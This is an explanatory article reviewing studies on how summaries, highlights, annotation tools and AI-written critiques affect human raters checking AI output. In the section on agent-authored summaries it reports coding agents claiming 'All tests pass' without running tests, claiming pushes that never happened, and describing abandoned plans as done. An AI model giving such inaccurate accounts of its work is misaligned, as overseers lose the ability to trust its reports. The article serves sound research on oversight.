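Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. This reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the correct probabilities, by 61%. An employer with several raters may therefore gain more by averaging their independent scores than by making each of them fill in a matrix. However, averaging won't reveal an error that every rater missed.

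### Judging a book from summaries of its parts

Notes require a rater to read everything first, but a summary can save most of the reading. In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used summaries in this way when they trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and paying raters to read a novel for every rating would have cost far too much.

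The model summarised short passages of the book, then combined neighbouring summaries into a summary of a longer stretch, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Raters compared a summary only with the text the model had used to write it, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of shorter summaries at higher levels. A rater could therefore judge a summary of ten chapters after reading a few pages.

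The weakness is that raters at the higher levels take the lower summaries as correct. If a summary of chapter 3 wrongly says that the butler left town, a summary of chapters 1 to 5 that repeats the mistake agrees with the summaries it was based on, so the rater at that level has no reason to mark it down. The tree of summaries makes it fairly easy to catch the mistake by tracing the claim back to the original passage, but only for someone who already suspects a problem.

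Summaries of summaries can also lose details. If each summary keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives three levels 51% of the time (0.8³). A model that summarises one passage may leave out a detail that becomes important only later, such as a knife in chapter 2 that matters in chapter 20.

Summarising can remove a contradiction without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a model summarises the bus report in this way. The summary of the first ten pages gives the fleet as 240 buses. The summary of the next ten gives the total cost but not the number of buses it covers, a reasonable omission in a short text. The final summary combines the two and gives that total as the cost of replacing 240 buses. Each summary is faithful to its source, so three raters could check one each and approve them all, although the report's main figure is wrong.

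Current models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need this procedure to summarize one, but a developer may still use it to make a long output reviewable for people. Coding agents seem weaker at combining parts than at describing them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits, the individual saved steps of a change, better than people did, while people wrote better summaries of whole pull requests. The study relied partly on automatic measures of text similarity, so it doesn't show how often an agent's summary would mislead a reviewer.

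### Do people judge well from AI summaries?

People who supervise AI agents often start with a summary, since the full record of an agent's work can run to hundreds of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and reports its steps in text and screenshots, with short summaries in between.

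In the first study, participants ran tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and checked further only if something in it seemed odd.

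The second study tested three ways of condensing the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a list showing the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between the three designs, so this ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach looked reasonable. They may well have been right about the approach, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price on one page, and a summary of the plan leaves out that mistake.

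In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, added a short summary, and linked each item to the relevant step. They compared this design with the ordinary display on eight tasks, four of which had wrong answers.

| | Ordinary display | Display with summary and list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
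| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Mean confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display. The two extra correct judgements came from fewer false alarms, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Participants became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, but the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were only eleven such judgements for each display. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, and the lists showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The researchers suspect these ticks added to the false confidence.

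Even when summaries don't improve accuracy, they can make the work feel easier. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), 16 people read legal judgments either as PDFs or in a tool that laid out the case in a fixed structure and linked each point to the original text. They reported less effort with the tool, and attributed this more to the lasting structure than to the shorter text. One participant said that with the PDF there was a lot to "think through and organize repeatedly". The links probably matter too. *HANSEL* (2026), which concerns web agents, points out that when a tool shows the source pages and the record of the agent's actions separately, users have to work out how they connect. However, as the cognitive load questionnaires showed for checklists, less effort doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

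Summaries may hurt skilled readers' understanding the most. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that Etkin and colleagues found that people with strong reading skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. The suggested reason is that the summaries left out details these readers would have used. Expert raters are skilled readers of their own subject, so an employer who gives them only summaries may waste some of the expertise it pays for.

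### Why an omission is invisible

A false statement in a summary gives the reader something to check, but an omission does not. Suppose two versions of the bus report are identical except that one calculates its costs for 240 buses and the other for 204, with the same total. A model summarises both as "replacing the fleet will pay for itself within twelve years". Someone who sees only that sentence has to give both reports the same verdict, so if only one report deserves to pass, one verdict will be wrong. Reading the summary more carefully can't help, because it leaves out the number of buses.

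Like sentence-by-sentence scoring, checking each sentence of a summary against its source reveals inventions and distortions but not omissions. To find important omissions, the rater has to read the source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Reading only a sample of pages takes less time, but the rater can easily miss a single decisive fact.

A participant in the last of the Magentic-UI studies described the same problem with an agent's research: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The participant could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Others asked to see what the agent had looked for but not found. A summary can include this if someone asks for it. In the aquarium task, a line such as "no child price found, so the total uses an estimate" would have exposed the most common fault.

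A second summary can also reveal an omission. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes comparing two AI summaries of a witness's testimony fact by fact and highlighting the facts that only one of them contains. If each summary independently leaves out 20% of the important facts, both will leave out a given important fact 4% of the time. But two summaries by the same model are unlikely to be independent, and the comparison can't show a fact that both omit. A list of facts that the work should contain, like the nuggets in Dietz's method, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any summary, but somebody has to know enough to write it.

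*First Impressions* (2026) studied shoppers' reviews shown with AI summaries of reviews. Participants were less likely to want more information when the summary and the reviews agreed, and more often felt they had too little when the two conflicted. It is sensible to want less information after agreement if the two sources are independent. But if a rater reads a summary of the bus report and then a few pages that the summary describes correctly, the agreement shows only that those pages contain no surprises.

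### When the author writes the summary

The model that did the work very often writes the summary too. A developer gives an agent a task and later reads its closing message. Reviewers use the agent's description of a pull request in the same way. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and can produce misleading ones in large numbers.

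*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with automatic logs of their actions in more than 5,000 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a closing message with four claims. On average, the message referred to about 9% of the actions. This share was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reader could hardly use an incomplete message as a warning sign.

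The 9% figure is less worrying than it sounds because many actions are routine, such as opening a file, and nobody wants to read about them. It also compares the log of the whole session with only the last message. Sessions averaged about seven written responses, so developers may have learned of earlier actions from earlier responses. The missing actions matter if they include ones a reviewer would have questioned, which the study did not measure.

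In one of its more worrying examples, an agent wrote "All tests pass", but according to its log, it had only searched through the test files, not run them. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no such command. When a person checked 99 claims against the logs, 63 had no action to support them. The researchers deliberately drew this sample from different categories of claim, including doubtful ones, so the proportion can't be generalized to all claims. Still, a reader can't take an agent's statement about results as evidence that the agent checked them.

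Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actual work (a rank correlation of 0.55). Their measure produces part of this correlation automatically. When the log of the work contains every planned step in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan, it also shares with the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents describe abandoned plans as if they had carried them out. A reviewer can still guard against this by comparing the plan with the log.

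If an agent misread its task, its own summary will probably also contain the misreading, a weakness that an outsider's summary lacks. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant had the agent order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The agent was reporting its own understanding of what it had done, and a separate model that looked at the basket might have counted correctly.

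Training on human ratings can reward reassuring summaries, just as it can reward plausible wrong answers. If raters judge an agent's work mainly from its own summary, an honest note that the tests did not run may lower the rating. None of these studies measured the size of this effect. A developer can reduce the incentive to write reassuring summaries by having raters check some of the claims against the log and heavily penalise unsupported ones.

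A better summary for a reviewer would concentrate on the agent's decisions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give examples of choices an agent might make without telling the user, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis or scoring answers by similarity of meaning when the instructions called for an exact match. Either choice may be reasonable, but it changes what the result means. They tested whether eight models could find such decisions in code and in records of agents' work. The models generally did better when a program had first grouped the evidence by activity and linked it to its source. The benchmark tested only models, so it doesn't show whether a list of these decisions would help people judge the work more accurately. The list would also omit any decision that the monitoring model overlooked.

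## Do annotation tools and machine-made highlights help?

A summary can leave out the fault a rater needs to see, whereas marks on the text keep every word in place and show the rater where to look. In some tools, the rater selects and labels each faulty passage, or error span. In others, a model marks suspect passages first, and the rater accepts, edits or deletes its marks and adds any that are missing.

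### Marking errors by hand

Researchers who evaluate translations have used error spans the most. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe two common methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained translator marks each error, chooses a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rates it minor or major. A formula then calculates the score, usually subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) has no categories, so it is faster and doesn't require specialists. After marking the errors, the rater scores the translation from 0 to 100, using the marks as a reminder but deciding how much each error matters.

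Marking spans does not make careless or hurried raters reliable. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers checked one-line selling points that a model had written from hotel descriptions. They marked anything that contradicted the description, took it out of context or had no basis in it. Each worker saw ten selling points, including two attention checks with an obvious error, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

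Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though the researchers had run three pilot studies, screened the workers and offered a bonus for passing. Many workers marked too much. Experts at the company later examined 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, and found no error in 32 of them. Only two of the 60 marks were on errors serious enough that a customer would probably ask for compensation or the company's reputation would suffer.

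Over-marking was worse when the hotel description was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find the supporting passage marked the claim as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to search with Ctrl+F. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because a search for "convenient location" won't find "a 5-minute walk from Mall of the Emirates". It can't explain every mistake, though. A worker who misses an error such as placing the Hudson River in Dubai probably isn't reading closely, however long the description is.

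Goyal and colleagues report the opposite mistake in an earlier study that used the FALTE tool, where raters rarely marked sound text but often missed errors. Twelve people worked through 160 summaries of books and films, averaging 36 sentences each, and looked for faults such as contradictions and repetitions within the summary. They had more practice than the hotel workers and did not have to look anything up in a source. The tasks also differ because a hotel worker who overlooks the supporting sentence raises a false alarm, while a rater who overlooks one half of a contradiction misses a real error.

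### Letting a model mark first

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether a model could do some of the searching for errors. Professional translators judged German translations of English passages that averaged 18 words. In the aided version, a program based on GPT-4 marked possible errors and rated each one minor or major. The translators corrected these marks and then gave their own score from 0 to 100. The researchers chose a program that tends to mark too much because deleting a wrong mark takes less time than scanning the whole text for a missed error.

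| | No marks | Model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage, after editing | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Agreement between raters' scores (rank correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement between a rater's first and repeat scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translations that raters scored below the intact version | 86% | 76% |

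The model's marks saved raters only six seconds per passage, or about 10%. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise the time per marked error, which fell from 71 seconds to 31. This doesn't mean that raters found errors twice as fast, because the model had already made an average of 1.51 marks per passage before they started.

The planted errors in the table come from attention checks, 12 for every 100 passages. For each check, the researchers damaged a translation and made sure the model's marks did not cover the damage, so a rater who looked only at the marks would miss it. In one example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Each rater saw both the damaged and the intact version, at different times.

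Raters who saw the model's marks flagged the damage more often than unaided raters, but gave the damaged version a lower score less often. Damaged translations averaged 52.6 in both conditions, so the marks did not make raters more lenient towards them overall. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the raters did not rely too much on the model. That is reasonable for errors as glaring as the squirrels, but noticing those mainly shows that a rater is reading at all. The same rater could still overlook an unmarked "204" that should be "240".

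Seeing the model miss an error in an attention check made raters more sceptical of its marks. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before the check and 73% in the document just after. This reaction is only partly right, because a missed error is a reason to read the unmarked text more carefully but is weaker evidence that the existing marks are wrong. In ordinary work, raters get this warning only if they notice the missed error.

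The model left about a quarter of the passages unmarked, and raters added no errors to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model misses little, and suggest saving almost 25% of the budget by not showing these passages to raters. But raters who trust the model would also leave unmarked passages alone. Skipping the passages changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. Like scoring a sample of sentences, though, this approach is better suited to ranking systems than to deciding whether to accept one document.

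Highlights seem to help people catch the serious errors they cover. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some saw possible errors highlighted, and others did not. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed statement or a changed number, and each kind of highlighting covered more than 62% of them. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors than those without.

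The translators hardly noticed this benefit. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". The highlights did not consistently save time either, as translators were often slower with them on medical texts and faster on social media posts. Some highlights marked passages that several earlier translators had changed, but most users did not find even these helpful. Only three translators per language worked with each kind of highlighting, and correcting a text is a different task from rating it, so these results are only a rough guide to how highlights would affect people who rate texts.

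How much effort it takes to disagree with the model also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions figures filled in by an AI. When they had to supply the right value for every entry they rejected, they corrected fewer errors, though they also changed fewer correct entries. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A tool should therefore let a rater reject a mark with one click and explain later. In the tool that Zouhar and colleagues used, raters had to delete a misplaced mark and draw a new one, even though moving it didn't change the score.

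### Accuracy or shared anchoring?

Shared marks can raise agreement without raising accuracy, as can a rubric that points every rater to the same passages. One reason is anchoring, in which people's judgements move towards a value they have already seen. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the marked errors instead of asking for a score, agreement between raters rose from 0.33 to 0.67, and they acknowledge that the shared marks caused this. They put more weight on the increase in agreement on the final scores, which the raters chose themselves, but anchoring may also explain some of that increase because the raters had looked at the same marks first.

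Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested for anchoring directly. Their annotators were five trained students who labelled the grammar of 360 sentences, including which word each word depends on and how. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two other students corrected the output of two parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar. The researchers then measured each parser against all three corrected versions:

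| Words the parser analysed correctly, measured against | Parser A (Turbo) | Parser B (RBG) |
|---|---|---|
| The version a person had started | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| The version corrected from parser A | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| The version corrected from parser B | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser seemed most accurate when it was scored against the students' corrections of its own output, and about a third of its apparent errors disappeared. The students had therefore left in many of the parser's choices they would not have made themselves.

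The students' tolerance also lowered the quality of the result. The fifth student compared the versions without knowing where they came from, and preferred the one a person had started in 57–64% of the disagreements. This rose to 74–85% where a student had approved a choice that only one parser had made, and fell to 52–58% where both parsers had made the same choice. A tool could therefore show only the marks on which two different models agree, though this would leave more errors unmarked.

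Developers should therefore not use corrected marks to judge the model that made them, as Zouhar and colleagues also warn. Their aided raters, who worked from marks made by a GPT-4 program, ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did the program itself. The researchers see this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model. If a company uses one model both to write reports and to mark their errors, the ratings may be too high for the same reason.

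Anchoring isn't always this strong. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts labelled kinds of reasoning in texts, such as the evaluation of evidence. Experts who saw a model's suggestions agreed with those who didn't as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other. But in one of the two subject areas, the experts' labels remained closer to the model's even after they stopped seeing its suggestions.

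Giving raters different starting marks is a better way to separate accuracy from anchoring. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues did this at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). Professional translators rated translations of news articles from scratch and later edited a set of existing marks, without knowing whether the marks were their own, another rater's or from one of two models. They clearly didn't approve everything, since they kept 81–83% of their own marks unchanged, 62–67% of another person's and about 48% of a model's.

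The researchers also planted false marks on randomly chosen words that no rater had marked. On average, raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German translations. The medians were lower, at 9% and 13.5%, because a few raters left far more unchanged than the rest, including one who left 79%. An employer could use planted false marks to find such raters.

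Riley and colleagues then compared pairs of raters who had started from different marks. One had edited their own marks, and the other had edited a third person's. Agreement on which characters were faulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.31 before editing to 0.37 afterwards for Chinese to English, and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English to German. This rise can't be explained by both raters anchoring on the same marks. The second reading probably helped people find errors they had missed, since raters who went over their own work added 30–41% more marks.

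Editing a model's marks also brought raters closer to these twice-checked human ratings in all but one comparison, which was a tie. The people who produced the twice-checked ratings had not edited the model's marks, so copying the model should not have brought raters closer to them. Editing took 2–12% less time than rating from scratch. However, the raters had already judged the same translations once, so rereading them may explain some of the improvement and the time saved. A fairer test would give the marks to people who had never seen the translations.

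Anchoring may have been stronger in the grammar study because a parser's choice often looks defensible, while a major error marked on a random word usually doesn't. The marks on a long AI report will include both plausible and absurd ones. Raters can probably dismiss the absurd ones easily, but they may accept a mark such as "this assumption is unsupported" because checking it would take ten minutes.

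### Finding the supporting passage

If the hotel workers over-marked because they couldn't find the evidence, a tool that points to it should help. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *UniSumEval* with crowd workers who checked summaries against sources of up to 10,462 words. For each summary sentence, the tool highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to it. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was 0.28 with these highlights alone. It was 0.55 when the tool also showed a model's verdict on the sentence, and 0.63 when it added the model's reasons.

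These figures don't show whether the highlights helped, because nobody worked without them, and most of the increase came with the model's verdict, which gave every worker the same starting point. To limit blind approval, Lee and colleagues mixed in sentences with a known answer, some with a false verdict, and rejected work that failed these checks. The remaining workers overturned 19% of the model's verdicts that a sentence contained an error and 2.6% of its verdicts that a sentence was correct. They used some judgement of their own, but the study had no independent reference labels to show whether their changes were right.

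Highlighting 30% of a 10,000-word source still leaves 3,000 words to search. Lee and colleagues chose a high share so that the tool would rarely leave out the relevant sentence. A lower share means less to read, but a worker who trusts the highlights is more likely to conclude that a true claim has no support.

The same technique could show a rater the fleet size from page 4 of the bus report when they reach the cost of 204 buses on page 17. However, none of these studies tested highlights for delocalised defects.

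Ordinary search may provide much of the benefit. In *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), 15 people answered questions by finding the relevant documents in a collection of 60, highlighting the passages they needed and writing an answer. The median time was 6 minutes with the AIANO tool and 10 minutes with a widely used annotation tool. Participants found 88% of the relevant documents with AIANO and 78% with the other tool. The share of their chosen documents that were relevant hardly changed (89% and 87%).

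Unlike the other tool, AIANO had full-text search and a model that drafted answers. The model worked from passages the participant had already highlighted, so search more likely explains why people found more documents. Both features may have saved time. The documents were only three to five sentences long, and participants were building a dataset rather than judging an AI's work, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much time a rater would save on a long report.

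### Highlights and links in the answer

A model can also highlight parts of its own answer to show which facts it used. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and use matching colours where those facts appeared in the answer. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student saw either highlighted answers only or the same answers without highlights. Students had up to two minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong.

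| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the answer was right | 79% | 84% |
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | 72% | 55% |
| Mean time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Highlights made the students about a quarter faster but also more willing to accept any answer. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If the two groups were about the same size, the published averages and spreads imply that the increase in wrong answers accepted is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), while the increase in right answers accepted easily could be (p ≈ 0.4).

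Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still raise overall accuracy because models are usually right. Based on their figures, this happens when more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 950 out of 1,000 answers were right, students with highlights would reject about 147 right answers instead of 201, but they would accept about 23 of the 50 wrong answers instead of 14. That is a good trade if rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, but a bad trade if the wrong answers include something as important as the cost of a bus fleet.

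The highlights show that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but the answer may still use that fact incorrectly. For example, it can copy every number accurately and then add two that it should have subtracted. Students may have taken the matching colours as a sign that someone had checked the reasoning.

Links to the source data seem safer. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote summaries of basketball games with references to a table of statistics in place of most numbers. A program then replaced each reference with the value copied from the table, and readers could point at one of these numbers to see its entry. The model could still choose the wrong entry or describe it wrongly.

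Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers created errors by replacing a reference with one to a different entry whose value differed by no more than 2. Participants found errors equally often with and without the links, but took 20% less time with them. They were also 5% more confident with the links and found the task 14% easier. Because the false number was linked to the entry it came from, anyone who followed the link could see the mistake. This may be why the links saved time without the loss of accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different tasks.

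In the bus report, such a link could take the rater from the figure of 204 on page 17 to a spreadsheet cell labelled "buses in service", which would show what the number means and where it came from. But the link on page 4 might lead, also correctly, to a cell labelled "buses owned". Both numbers would pass the check, and the rater would still have to notice that the report treats them as the same fleet.

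## Do AI-written critiques help raters find more flaws?

A highlight shows a rater where to look, while a critique also describes what is wrong. In the bus report, a critique might read, "Page 4 gives 240 buses, but the table on page 17 gives costs for 204." A rater can confirm this in a minute by opening the two pages. Critiques could therefore help with delocalised defects, which raters have to find themselves when they use checklists and rubrics.

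Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, started from the premise that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. This is plausible for one of the tasks they gave models, sorting a long list of words alphabetically. If a critique names two neighbouring words that are in the wrong order, anyone can check that pair without reading the rest of the list.

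Other critiques take much longer to check. If a critique claims that the bus report never mentions charging stations, the rater has to search the whole report, including the appendices, to be sure. A model can easily make false claims of this kind, which take the rater a long time to refute.

A critique also can't help with a flaw that the model fails to detect, and a rater may assume that an answer has no flaws if the critique mentions none. Sometimes a model detects a flaw but doesn't report it clearly. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell whether an answer was flawed with how well the models' critiques exposed the flaw. The models seemed to detect flaws that their critiques did not report, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

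Newer models also miss flaws. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (small code changes) to the web framework Django. In 290 reviews, a model accepted a patch that stronger tests showed to be wrong. A rater who trusted those reviews would have accepted the faulty code too.

### Early experiments on summaries and short answers

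In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters listed every flaw they could find in short summaries of texts roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and people wrote a third set that deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. With each summary, some raters also saw up to eight critiques from a GPT-3-style model, which they could adopt with one click, edit or ignore.

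Raters who had critiques reported about 50% more flaws and did not take noticeably longer. The deliberately flawed summaries provide the best test, because the people who wrote them knew what the flaw was and could judge the raters' other complaints.

| Summaries with a deliberate flaw | No critiques | Model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
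| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

These figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Raters therefore found about two more real flaws for every extra false alarm. Across all the summaries, the biggest increase was in minor flaws, although raters also reported more major and critical ones.

Aided raters adopted about as many AI-written critiques as unaided raters wrote themselves. Since the aided raters' total was only about 50% higher, they must have written roughly half as many of their own as unaided raters did. This may be harmless, because the list already included some of the flaws they would have found, but they may also have searched less.

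With critiques, raters also found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54% without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There were no reference labels for these ratings, so the lower ones were not necessarily more accurate. The researchers had first tried having raters compare answers, as raters often do in model training, but found that task harder to work with.

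Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, ran a similar test on answers of three or four sentences about climate change. Their raters had relevant degrees, and GPT-4 wrote the critiques, quoting Wikipedia where it disputed the content. The researchers wrote 30 examples with one known issue each and showed every example to three raters. At least two of the three raters caught the issue in 77% of the examples when they had critiques and in 60% when they did not.

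That is 23 examples compared with 18, and a difference of five could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06) even if the critiques never caused raters to miss an issue. Every example contained an issue, so the test doesn't show how often critiques persuade raters to reject a sound answer. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may convince raters of false issues.

Bulian and colleagues also counted the issues that raters reported in GPT-4's ordinary answers. Raters who had never seen critiques reported the fewest, and raters with critiques reported the most. Raters who had used critiques in earlier studies, but had none this time, fell in between. Bulian and colleagues suggest that raters learn from the critiques. But the two groups without critiques were different people, and nobody checked whether the additional issues were real. Earlier critiques may just have made the raters stricter.

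### A critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, went further and trained a GPT-4 model, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Training a critic on human ratings has an obvious problem, because raters who overlook a bug can't reward the critique that finds it. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, got around this by having contractors plant the bugs:

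1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug and describes it.
2. The contractor tries an existing critic on the code three times, and should keep the bug only if the critic misses it at least once.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor scores whether each one caught the planted bug, covered all the serious problems, and invented problems or complained about trifles.
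4. The researchers use the overall scores to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to create several references to the same list, so anything added to one appeared in all of them. The bug is one short line, and a critique can explain it in a sentence.

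McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On model-written code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

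A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the researchers generated many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces more complete critiques, but they also contain more invented problems. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for training ChatGPT. The best size should depend on how long a false alarm takes to check and how much harm a missed bug does.

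Other contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The edited critiques were much more complete than those people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unaided human ones. Adjusting the length bonus alone could not make CriticGPT's critiques as complete with so few false or trivial complaints.

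However, contractors from the same pool also judged which problems were invented. A contractor who doesn't recognise an obscure but real bug may delete it from a draft, and another who doesn't recognise it either may count it as invented when rating a critique that includes it. The comparison could therefore make the human editing look better than it was.

Researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. People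 also had to check the remaining three quarters or so of its reports, which did not lead to a much lower rating.

The code in these experiments was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also did not test whether training ChatGPT on ratings made with the critic's help would improve it. They point out that a critic can remove some human biases but add its own.

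### When reviewers see the critique first

A more independent trial found much less benefit. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted between one and seven issues. They did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that named every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

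| | No critique | GPT-4's critique | Complete critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, issues kept from the critique (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Review time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's critiques named 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who received the critiques added only 4.7 issues beyond those they kept from the critique, compared with 7.7 found by developers working alone. They also concentrated on the lines that the critique mentioned. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues, and the extra issues that GPT-4 named were less serious on average than the planted ones.

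The results with the complete critique show that people will accept correct comments, but the critique contained no false ones, so we can't tell whether people would reject those. The critique also didn't save time, since the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. None of the differences in time, faster or slower, were statistically significant.

With so few reviews, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The published estimate implies that GPT-4's critique could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. Most of the issues, such as duplicated passages, affected how easy the code would be to maintain rather than whether it worked. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Reviewers who start from a critique tend to stay close to it and miss the issues it misses, and this result is more likely to hold for newer models.

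### Does the person still add anything?

If a critic finds more flaws than people do, the person's contribution depends on two things. Suppose the critic finds a share c of the flaws, the person accepts a share k of those correct comments, and the person also finds a share h of the flaws that the critic missed. The team's detection rate is then

c × k + (1 − c) × h

If the critic finds 80% of the flaws and the person wrongly rejects 5% of its correct comments, the share of flaws the team catches falls by 4 percentage points. To make up for this, the person has to find a fifth of the flaws the critic missed. If the critic finds 95% and the person rejects correct comments at the same rate, the person has to find 95% of the flaws it missed, which is unlikely because those are probably the hardest to find. With a critic that good, the person mostly helps by removing false alarms.

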